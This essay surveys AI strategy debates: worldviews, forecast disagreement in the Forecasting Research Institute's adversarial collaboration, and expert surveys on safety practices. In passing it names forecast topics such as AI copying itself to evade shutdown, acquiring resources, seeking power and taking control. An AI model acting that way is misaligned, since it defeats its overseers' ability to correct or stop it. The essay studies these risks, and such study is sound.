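# Agreement on Forecasts and Agreement on Action in AI Strategy

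## Agreeing on forecasts and agreeing on actions

AI strategy is the study of how governments, companies and researchers should steer the development of advanced artificial intelligence. People who work on it differ mainly in their timelines, meaning their forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability, and in how likely they think it is to cause a catastrophe. Many of them still endorse the same policies. Some also claim that a few measures deserve support whatever one's forecast, including testing AI models for dangerous abilities, protecting trained models from theft, and using control over specialised chips to shape AI development.

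Belief convergence occurs when people's empirical forecasts move closer together. Action convergence occurs when their judgements about what should be done move closer together, whether or not their forecasts do. Both terms describe change over time, but much of the evidence, such as a joint letter or a vote, shows people's positions at a single point in time and not how they reached them.

### Four combinations

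The easiest case to picture is agreement on both the forecast and the action. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) reports that it had 1,324 signatures. The signatories endorsed the forecast that there is a real risk of AI development accelerating beyond human ability to understand or control the results, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that development.

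Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since about 2001, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen disagree on both forecasts and actions. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) puts Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance of human extinction above 95% and cites Andreessen among those who expect AI to take over human tasks without ending civilisation. Yudkowsky wants to shut AI development down, while Andreessen, according to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, wants to speed it up and opposes regulation.

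People can also agree on forecasts but disagree on policy. The essay *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* describes "boosters" and "doomers" who agree only on timelines. Both think that something like human-level AI may arrive within a few years, but they disagree about whether it is dangerous. In a clearer case, the disagreement is about values. A founder of effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in late 2022, calls himself a post-humanist and holds that intelligence must move to non-biological substrates to spread to the stars. He and an AI safety advocate could assign the same probability to machines displacing humanity, but the safety advocate would call that outcome the worst possible loss and he would call it progress. More evidence about timelines would therefore not bring their policies together.

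Opponents of a moratorium on state AI regulation defeated it without needing to agree on forecasts. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the measure, which would have penalised states for regulating AI. Steve Bannon, Marjorie Taylor Greene and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had campaigned against it alongside Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. Justen traces the opposition on the populist right to distrust of large technology companies and to worries about jobs, child safety and religious values. People can share these concerns without having a view on when AI will surpass humans. The coalition defeated a second attempt that November, but in December President Trump bypassed it with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Blocking a measure requires less agreement than designing one, because allies don't have to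 agree on what should replace it.

### Four worldviews

People's forecasts are usually part of a wider worldview. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a worldview as a set of assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, methods, predictions and possibly values that reinforce one another. Four such worldviews matter most for the policies at issue.

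Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known holders of the **normal-technology view**, which holds that AI will spread through society gradually and that people can keep it under control with ordinary institutions. Their central argument is that new technologies spread slowly. Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and ways of working. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades too, however fast the underlying methods improve. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who puts the risk of extinction at zero, belongs to a broader camp with similar expectations.

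The **superintelligence view** is that AI may soon far exceed human ability, and that losing control of it is a leading risk. Yudkowsky holds the starkest version. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, gave the view more credibility in 2023 when they signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too. Proponents of the view argue that developers will probably build superintelligent systems before they know how to make them pursue their operators' goals, and that a system that plans better than its overseers could defeat any attempt to correct it afterwards.

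Holders of the **national-competition view** think the main strategic question is which state leads in AI. Amadori and colleagues cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*, as a clear example of the strong form, in which the first state to build superintelligence could easily neutralise its rivals' defences. People who hold this form expect rapid progress, as holders of the superintelligence view do, but assume that the operators will stay in control. A milder form is almost universal in Washington, but it does little to determine policy. Justen points out that advocates of strict chip export controls and advocates of liberal chip sales both say their policy will beat China.

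The **open-development view** is that AI should be widely available because concentrated control is the greater danger. In practice, this often means open weights, where the developer publishes the learned numbers that make up a trained model so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. *Radical Optionality* recounts that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration" as a way to avoid a closed, centralised future. Much of the view's political influence comes from companies. Nvidia and Microsoft led a coalition of more than a hundred companies behind a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026), which compares open weights to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. Axios noted in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that chip sellers have an interest in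 open weights, since every additional model creates demand for Nvidia's products.

Many people mix these views. The open-weights letter does so too, since its backers presented openness as the way to keep the United States ahead, according to Fortune's *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor also favour open release, with some caution. Anthropic's leaders warn about losing control of AI and also want to deny China advanced chips. The Internet Governance Project calls this pairing incoherent because any worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation. That judgement is too quick, because a person can fear both dangers at once, and Amadori and colleagues find that many who expect a decisive race also see a substantial chance of catastrophe. Such people face a practical difficulty, since the measures they want against one danger may interfere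 with those against the other.

### A threshold rule

A simple expected-value rule shows how people with very different forecasts can support the same measure. A person supports it if

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of catastrophe, r the share of that risk which the measure removes, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the cost of the measure. The left-hand side is the expected loss avoided.

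Take two people who agree that a measure would remove 10% of the risk. One puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, the other at 20%. For the sceptic the expected benefit is 0.001 × 0.1 × L, or 0.01% of L. For the worrier it is 0.2 × 0.1 × L, or 2% of L. Their verdicts then depend on the cost:

| Cost of the measure | Person with p = 0.1% | Person with p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.01% of L | Supports | Supports |
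| Between 0.01% and 2% of L | Opposes | Supports |
| Over 2% of L | Opposes | Opposes |

If both value the loss at $100 trillion, the sceptic will pay up to $10 billion to remove a tenth of the risk, and the worrier up to $2 trillion. Despite the 200-fold gap in their forecasts, both would therefore support a reporting requirement that costs industry $500 million a year for a decade, if it really does remove that much risk. Both would reject a measure with the same effect that costs more than $2 trillion. They disagree only about measures that cost between $10 billion and $2 trillion.

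The size of L matters a great deal. *Radical Optionality* starts from a distinct possibility of a transition at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution, and concludes that virtually anything governments can do to improve the odds even marginally will be worth its cost. If L is very large, the rule gives an enormous figure even at the sceptic's 0.01%. But L depends on values. A person who counts all the future generations that extinction would prevent gets a far larger L than one who counts only people now alive, and the accelerationist's post-humanism may reduce it to zero.

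Most real measures also have some benefit unrelated to catastrophe. If B is that benefit, the condition becomes p × r × L + B > C. When B alone exceeds C and the measure does not add to the risk, the measure is worth taking whatever the value of p. A hospital that hardens its computers against AI-assisted attack also keeps out ordinary criminals, so even someone who puts p at zero can have reason to pay for the work.

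In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object to the whole exercise. Insurers can price car accidents because they have records of many similar events, and poker players can compute odds because they have an exact model of the game. They argue that forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, so the forecasts are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. The costs are at least as uncertain, because nobody knows how to quantify a breach of the principle that the state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people reject. These are good reasons for a government not to set policy by plugging numbers into the formula, but they are weaker objections to using it to explain why people who do hold such estimates can end up on the same side.

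### Measures whose sign is in dispute

The table assumes that both people think the measure helps. They could instead disagree about its sign, meaning whether it does more good than harm. Suppose the sceptic believes the measure would raise the risk by 5%. Then r is −5%, the left-hand side of the rule is −0.005% of L, and the sceptic opposes the measure even if it is free. The two would agree only if one of them changed their mind about how the measure works, or if its side benefits outweighed the harm.

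Nonproliferation, policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, is the leading example. Its tools include export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open weights. On the superintelligence view, it is attractive and perhaps necessary, because governments can monitor a handful of developers but not thousands. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, expect it to make matters worse in the long run. When many products rely on the same few models, a flaw in one model exposes all the products built on it, much as computer worms once spread among computers running Microsoft Windows. A society that relies on keeping AI scarce will also have weak defences when a model leaks. And if only a few companies can build the best models, only their own researchers get the deep access that safety research needs.

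Open release of model weights produces the same dispute in reverse. Supporters expect it to spread defensive tools and limit monopoly. Axios reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a developer cannot revoke or update weights after releasing them. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They say open release would help if AI is normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they advise governments to pursue it while staying ready to change course.

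Narayanan and Kapoor generally advise preferring policies that remain "helpful, or at least not harmful" if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. An intervention is robust in this sense if people judge it helpful or at least harmless under every worldview considered. Their candidates include early warning systems, mandatory reporting of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers, and they hope for consensus on these. But they share one worldview, and their list records what they expect people with other worldviews to accept, which is weaker evidence of consensus than those people's own agreement.

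Even people who share a worldview can struggle to tell whether a policy would help or harm. Nick Marsh wrote *Early US policy priorities for AGI* as a guest post for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario *AI 2027* describes a rapid path to superintelligence. He warns that some proposals look excellent at first but fail once one traces their effects through a scenario. He ended up confident in only two recommendations, and most of the group's staff tentatively agree with them.

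### Agreement without a shared theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein studied how people reach such agreements in practice. Judges who differ deeply about morality still have to decide cases together, and in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) he argued that they do it through incompletely theorized agreements, in which they settle on a result and a narrow reason for it without trying to agree on fundamental principles. People can likewise support a law that protects endangered species without agreeing on why. Some feel obligations to nature, some value stable ecosystems, and others think an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

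Sunstein's best illustration is the US Sentencing Commission. Some people urged its seven members to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, and others wanted sentences that would deter crime. The members could not agree on a ranking, and no evidence linked fine differences in punishment to preventing crime. They gave up on theory and based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had handed down.

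In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), Sunstein writes that people who disagree about an abstraction "move to a level of greater particularity". He contrasts this with the philosopher John Rawls, who was more interested in how people who disagree about particulars can agree on abstract principles. Sunstein recognises that incomplete agreements can also take this second form. Legislators have often been able to create a regulatory agency only by telling it to be "reasonable" or to leave "a margin of safety", and officials who took no part in that agreement must later decide what those words mean. In a nominal agreement, people agree only on wording and may still disagree completely about what anyone must do.

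Sunstein argues that agreements on particulars let busy people get on with decisions and spare the losers a defeat on their deepest convictions. But such agreements can still be wrong. Everyone may agree on what a rule barring people under twenty from working means, and it would still be a bad rule. The Sentencing Commission may have kept old prejudices along with the old averages. Sunstein also built his case around judges, who have little time and a weak democratic mandate, and he accepts that people in democratic politics may argue openly from grand theories. AI policy is mostly democratic politics. Many of its disputes are also about facts that later evidence could settle, so the parties have more reason to keep arguing than judges who disagree about the nature of equality.

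Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy. They were concerned about a split between researchers working on present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and those working on the long-term risks of far more capable systems. They feared that policymakers would come to treat a quarrelling field as a set of interest groups, and they drew on three historical cases to support this concern. A public feud over nanotechnology in 2003 entrenched a caricature of that field, while scientists who maintained broad agreement on concrete goals helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles. Their other example of success is the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Three selected cases cannot show that unity caused the successes, and Stix and Maas claim only that similar dynamics may apply to AI.

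Stix and Maas argue that the two camps can set theory aside and back a common policy under two conditions. The camps' underlying disagreement must be relatively intractable, either because no resolution is near or because nobody has time to work through it, and the camps must urgently need to deal with a shared practical problem. For example, rules against opaque technological manipulation of citizens appeal both to people who worry about surveillance by today's companies and to people who fear that a future regime could use AI to make its values permanent. Stix and Maas also propose common work on military AI, disinformation and norms of caution in publishing research that could be misused.

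Stix and Maas conceded that such an agreement can be brittle, because the parties have never worked out where it stops and may discover the boundary only when the technology changes. It is a stopgap, and a premature one could cut short a conversation that would have led both camps to prefer a different policy. They worried most that the parties would settle on a vague principle, such as that developers should ensure responsible AI, and stop examining their differences without gaining any policy in return. They also acknowledged that the proposal assumes AI policy is urgent. The problem of sign is a further limit, because Stix and Maas were reconciling two camps that were both inclined to caution, and a person with the open-development view may regard norms against publishing research as harmful in themselves.

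The split may be less deep than it looks. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, treat the two sides, which they call Ethics and Alignment, as stereotypes that hide a more complicated reality. The dispute was still going in 2024, when Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, told "doomers" and "ethicists" that their attacks on each other were helping industry lobbyists. They also argued that several policies could satisfy both camps, "each for their own reasons".

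Their proposals are more concrete than those of 2021. Government should pay for its own AI expertise and fund the science of measuring what AI systems can do, since existing tests are so poorly standardised that marketing teams can choose the results they like. Independent auditors should check companies' systems, which would be useful both to people worried about biased hiring software and to people worried about extinction. The auditors could perhaps answer to a public body like the one that oversees the auditors of listed companies, and federal agencies could require certification before buying. Arnold and Toner also want a public system for tracking incidents, as aviation has, disclosure rules for high-stakes AI, and clear legal liability for harm.

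They based the list on their own research and on conversations with advocates, and did not survey either camp. Both camps they chose already agreed that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it. Adding the other worldviews shortens the list. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, have reservations about liability, because it is often unclear what caused a harm and the threat of lawsuits may discourage development. Disclosure and audits have wider support. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan name transparency, auditing and legal protection for outside safety researchers as areas where holders of the normal-technology view and their opponents agree. They say the federal government has yet to take concrete action on any of these, and they blame the many veto points in American lawmaking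 more than any dispute about AI.

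## The adversarial collaboration that left forecasts far apart

If people who disagree about AI could reach similar forecasts through argument, we would have less need for policies that suit several forecasts at once. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought the two sides together to see whether they can. The first attempt, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about long-term threats to humanity. The participants were subject specialists and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasting. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither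 side had materially changed the other's views.

Some readers thought the tournament had been a poor test. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had not heard the arguments about AI extinction before the tournament, and that a couple of months, split among a dozen topics, was too little time to absorb those arguments. A participant complained that few of the experts knew much about machine learning. The institute designed a second study partly to answer these criticisms.

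### How the study worked

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents must characterise each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Twenty-two people took part over eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament, chosen because they had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 people in the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the study, suggested the first candidates, and a wider search found others.

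The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics prepared by reading *Most Important Century*, an essay series by Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and related material on AI risk. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The two groups argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. On the calls, each had to summarise the other's view before they looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Participants then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four fuller questions.

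The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year. Under this narrow definition, the question would resolve as "no" if AI took control of the world but left a large and prosperous human population alive. One reader of the institute's summary objected that focusing on extinction could mislead, because an extremely bad outcome of some kind might be five times as likely.

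### Forecasts before and after

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. The ratio between the two medians fell from 250 to about 170. The two groups' final forecasts did not overlap, although the highest forecast among the sceptics, 2%, was close to the lowest in the concerned group, 2.4%.

Debate explains little of even this movement. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six attributed this to how policymakers and the public responded to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. Only one cited something closer to an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, so the scenario changed more than the level of worry. Five sceptics raised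 their forecasts and four lowered them, and the group's average fell slightly while its median rose.

Rosenberg and colleagues found no sign that the groups had simply misunderstood each other. At the end, the researchers asked participants for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists matched closely. Members of both groups wrote that the sceptics doubt the risk because many things would have to go wrong together, killing everyone is hard, and little of the argument for risk is backed by real-world evidence. The sceptics could explain instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to acquire resources and resist being shut down, because both help with almost any goal. But summarising an argument is a modest test of understanding, and some participants still thought the other group had misread them.

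Only the sceptics also had assigned reading and sessions with specialists, and they put in more than twice as many hours as the worried group. The result is therefore good evidence that the case for AI risk doesn't persuade careful sceptics who study it, but weaker evidence about how worried people would respond if they studied the sceptical case as thoroughly.

### What would change their minds

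For each crux, participants estimated how likely it was to happen and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did. The researchers calculated the remaining number, the chance of catastrophe if the crux does not happen, from the rule

P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C)

where U is the catastrophe and C the crux. In their example, Alice puts catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would raise her forecast to 28% if it did. Her forecast must then fall to 15.7% if it does not. The value of information of a question is the amount of uncertainty about U that a person expects to lose by learning the answer to C. For Alice it is about 2% of what she would gain from an oracle who told her whether the catastrophe will happen.

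Real participants got about as much from the best questions. The most informative one for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more in 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue intended goals, would say their estimates had halved. Both questions were about whether people the group already trusted would change their minds. The lists had nothing in common below the top places. The sceptics wanted to know about new lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power, while the concerned group wanted to know about progress on alignment and war between major powers.

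Six questions had no value to the median person in either group, including whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require developers to test AI systems before deploying them. Participants could have thought testing useful and still given the testing question no value. They were forecasting risk in a world where the rule exists, and a government might pass such a rule because AI had become alarming. That higher risk could cancel out the reduction from testing.

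A second measure, the value of discrimination, captures how far a question would narrow or widen the gap between two people. The researchers calculated it for all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The best question for closing the gap asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The pair in the middle of the ranking were a sceptic and a concerned participant with the aliases Blake and Yael:

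| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast at the time | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave a 15% chance that testers would find the abilities, and Yael gave 31.5%. Combining their odds gives 22.2%. Using that figure to weight the two possible gaps between their forecasts gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than at the start. Rosenberg and colleagues measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and put the reduction at 5.35%.

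Even that small narrowing depends on combining the odds. By Yael's own odds, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster cannot expect new evidence to move her forecast in a known direction. The narrowing would come mainly from testers not finding the abilities, which would make the concerned group a little less worried. If testers did find them, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold increase that would still leave the groups far apart.

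Some evidence would drive them further apart. If the five alignment researchers did not become less worried, a concerned participant called Riley would raise their forecast from 30% to 33.8%, while a sceptic called Claire would stay at 0.0000001%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would ignore the researchers' opinion either way.

No single question did better, and the Forecasting Research Institute points out that if a better one existed, the two sides would probably already disagree less. The sceptics' low starting point also limits them, since someone at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever going above 1%. But the researchers never asked what would happen if several cruxes resolved the same way, so the combined effect could be larger than the 5%. Measurement alone may not help much. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), a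 pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters, notes that people still disagree considerably about what measurements of AI's ability to do AI research imply.

### Agreement over longer horizons

The groups were much closer on how far AI would advance. The median sceptic put a 90% chance on AI exceeding human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant 88%. They also gave similar totals for a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. The set included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The median total was 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the concerned group, but they expected the harm at very different times:

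| Period | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |

(The columns don't add up to the totals because each figure is a separate median.)

Part of this agreement comes from the wider definition. The median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1% and the chance of the broader set of outcomes at 7.6%, so most of the added risk lies in disasters that humanity survives. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 1% and 32%.

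The sceptics also expected a long delay between capable AI and dominant AI. The median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450 when asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". The sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely. A delay of four centuries matters for policy because it would leave time to correct mistakes, and the concerned group thinks nobody will have that time.

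Many sceptics nevertheless found their own forecasts worrying. One applied the threshold rule, writing that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy response, since both were "too damn high". The study did not systematically ask participants which policies they supported, so it cannot show how many reasoned this way.

### Where the disagreement starts

Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the dispute to assumptions that are not specific to AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, which the concerned group was more willing to act on.

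Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the same starting points in public debate. They used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into conclusions and premises, and to label each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or a value. They then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and identified the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled the others. Causal beliefs made up 29% of the premises but 40% of the roots, and forecasts made up 11% of the premises but 26% of the roots. Current facts made up 39% of the premises but 19% of the roots. Values made up 11% of the roots.

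Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy are a typical example. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from the failure of a bad one.

The method has weak points. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and speakers often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer more than two-fifths of the value premises. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they did not check the later judgements about which disagreements were roots. Koçak and colleagues take some reassurance from the adversarial collaboration, where participants had weeks to bring out hidden values and still disagreed mainly about causal models and forecasts. If they are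 right, few disputes about extinction are with accelerationists who would welcome humanity's replacement, and most are over questions that evidence could in principle settle. However, the decisive evidence may arrive after governments have had to choose.

A survey of 111 AI experts points to another possible cause. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that their beliefs formed two clusters. People with the "controllable tool" outlook thought that future AI would have no goals of its own, humans could always switch it off, and others overstated catastrophic risks. They also tended to want artificial general intelligence sooner. People with the "uncontrollable agent" outlook expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they knew more of the concepts used in safety research. Only 21% of all respondents knew one of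 these concepts, instrumental convergence, well or fairly well.

Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain more scepticism than real disagreement does. The adversarial collaboration counts against this, because its sceptics knew the arguments well enough to restate them but remained sceptical. People may also read the safety literature because they already worry about AI, rather than worry because they have read it. Field's own experiment provides little support for the theory. Respondents read either one of three short warnings about advanced technology or a short, ordinary news article, and their views barely changed.

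Yet 77% of Field's respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. However, agreeing that researchers should be concerned commits a respondent to very little, and the sample was small and probably skewed. About 10% of the people Field emailed replied, those interested in safety may have been more likely to reply, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the work.

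### How forecasts have moved since 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, but both groups expected at least one prominent AI milestone too late. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). In 2022, the superforecasters had expected the first gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030. The groups' similar overall accuracy gives no reason to trust one over the other about 2100, though the superforecasters were further off on this question.

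The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that most forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting. The experts also disagreed widely among themselves. About half the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's uncertainty.

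By spring 2026 the panel's expectations had risen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* repeats a question from nine months earlier about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups roughly halved because the superforecasters moved further. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, falling further behind the experts'. Individually, 74% of respondents stayed within one point of their earlier answer, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

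At the other end of the range, the people who already had the shortest timelines have shortened them again. In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the group's forecasts had barely changed. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* brought them forward sharply. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the shortest timeline had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in November in *"I was seriously wrong"*.

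The median expert on the institute's panel, by contrast, expected artificial general intelligence by 2050. The definition was demanding: a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts gave that answer before the November updates and about a different milestone, so the difference between the two dates is not a direct measure of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to take decades, are even further away. Forecasters have mostly been moving in the same direction. The gap between experts and superforecasters is closing, while the AI Futures Project is moving further ahead of both.

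Agreeing more closely on timelines would not necessarily bring estimates of risk together. The groups in the adversarial collaboration already agreed that very capable AI would probably exist by 2100, but their estimates of catastrophe still differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Participants also disagreed about whether catastrophe would become more likely if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten said it would, eight said it would become less likely, and four said the growth would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

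## Expert surveys on what should be done

The natural baseline for measuring convergence on action is Luke Muehlhauser's *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021). Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's grant-making on AI governance, with a focus on how AI could affect the long-term future. After hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field, he reported "very little consensus" on which were even net positive. He thought there might be less consensus than a few years earlier, partly because the field had more veterans and so more views.

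He meant intermediate goals, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities later defined as goals for reducing extreme AI risk that are more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. In its analogy to global health, developing cheaper malaria vaccines would be an intermediate goal, between the general aim of saving lives and an intervention such as a grant to one laboratory.

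The veterans Muehlhauser described could not agree on whether faster or slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely, so they could hardly agree on whether to speed it up or slow it down. This lack of clarity limited whom Open Philanthropy could fund. Very few people shared its long-term outlook, but with clearer goals it could have funded others who were pursuing the same goals for their own reasons.

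His account is a limited baseline because it is one person's impression of conversations within a small circle, with no count of who thought what. Even then, Open Philanthropy considered a few goals clearly worth pursuing, including some lines of technical safety research. In a footnote, Muehlhauser listed possible layers of defence for high-stakes AI projects, including secure hardware for model weights, background checks on staff and whistleblower policies, but he did not say how many veterans favoured them. Some of the agreement that later surveys found may therefore have existed in 2021, before anyone had measured it.

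Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, was the first attempt to measure expert agreement on what should be done. In October and November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, the organisation sent questions to 229 people it believed knew the field, and 107 replied. It asked how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals. It also asked for their overall plan for managing advanced AI, their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe and their timelines. With those answers, an analyst could check whether people with different forecasts favour the same goals. But the public announcement gives no results, and Rethink Priorities set conditions on sharing the summary.

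### Fifty practices for AI companies

Six months later, a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, found far more agreement. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts to take the survey, reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, and received 51 replies between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Respondents rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and could also answer "I don't know". They had to answer 30 of the statements and could skip the other 20.

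On average, 85% of respondents agreed with a given practice and fewer than 5% disagreed. Seven practices, including dangerous capability evaluations, pre-deployment risk assessments and third-party audits of models, had the support of 98% of respondents (50 of 51). The one respondent who did not support dangerous capability evaluations answered "I don't know".

Only one practice failed to win a majority, which was notifying other companies before deploying a powerful model. Of the 38 people who rated it, 16 agreed and five disagreed, while the rest were neutral or did not know. Opposition was strongest to four other statements:

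| Companies should... | Disagreed | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Not deploy models much more capable than any existing model | 16% | 57% |
| Let researchers from rival companies scrutinise models before deployment | 15% | 59% |
| Not open-source powerful models unless they can show it is safe enough | 14% | 84% |
| Treat major updates like new models, including a new risk assessment | 14% | 80% |

Even these percentages represent only six or seven people each. All four practices would require companies to give something up, such as a lead over competitors, secrecy or speed.

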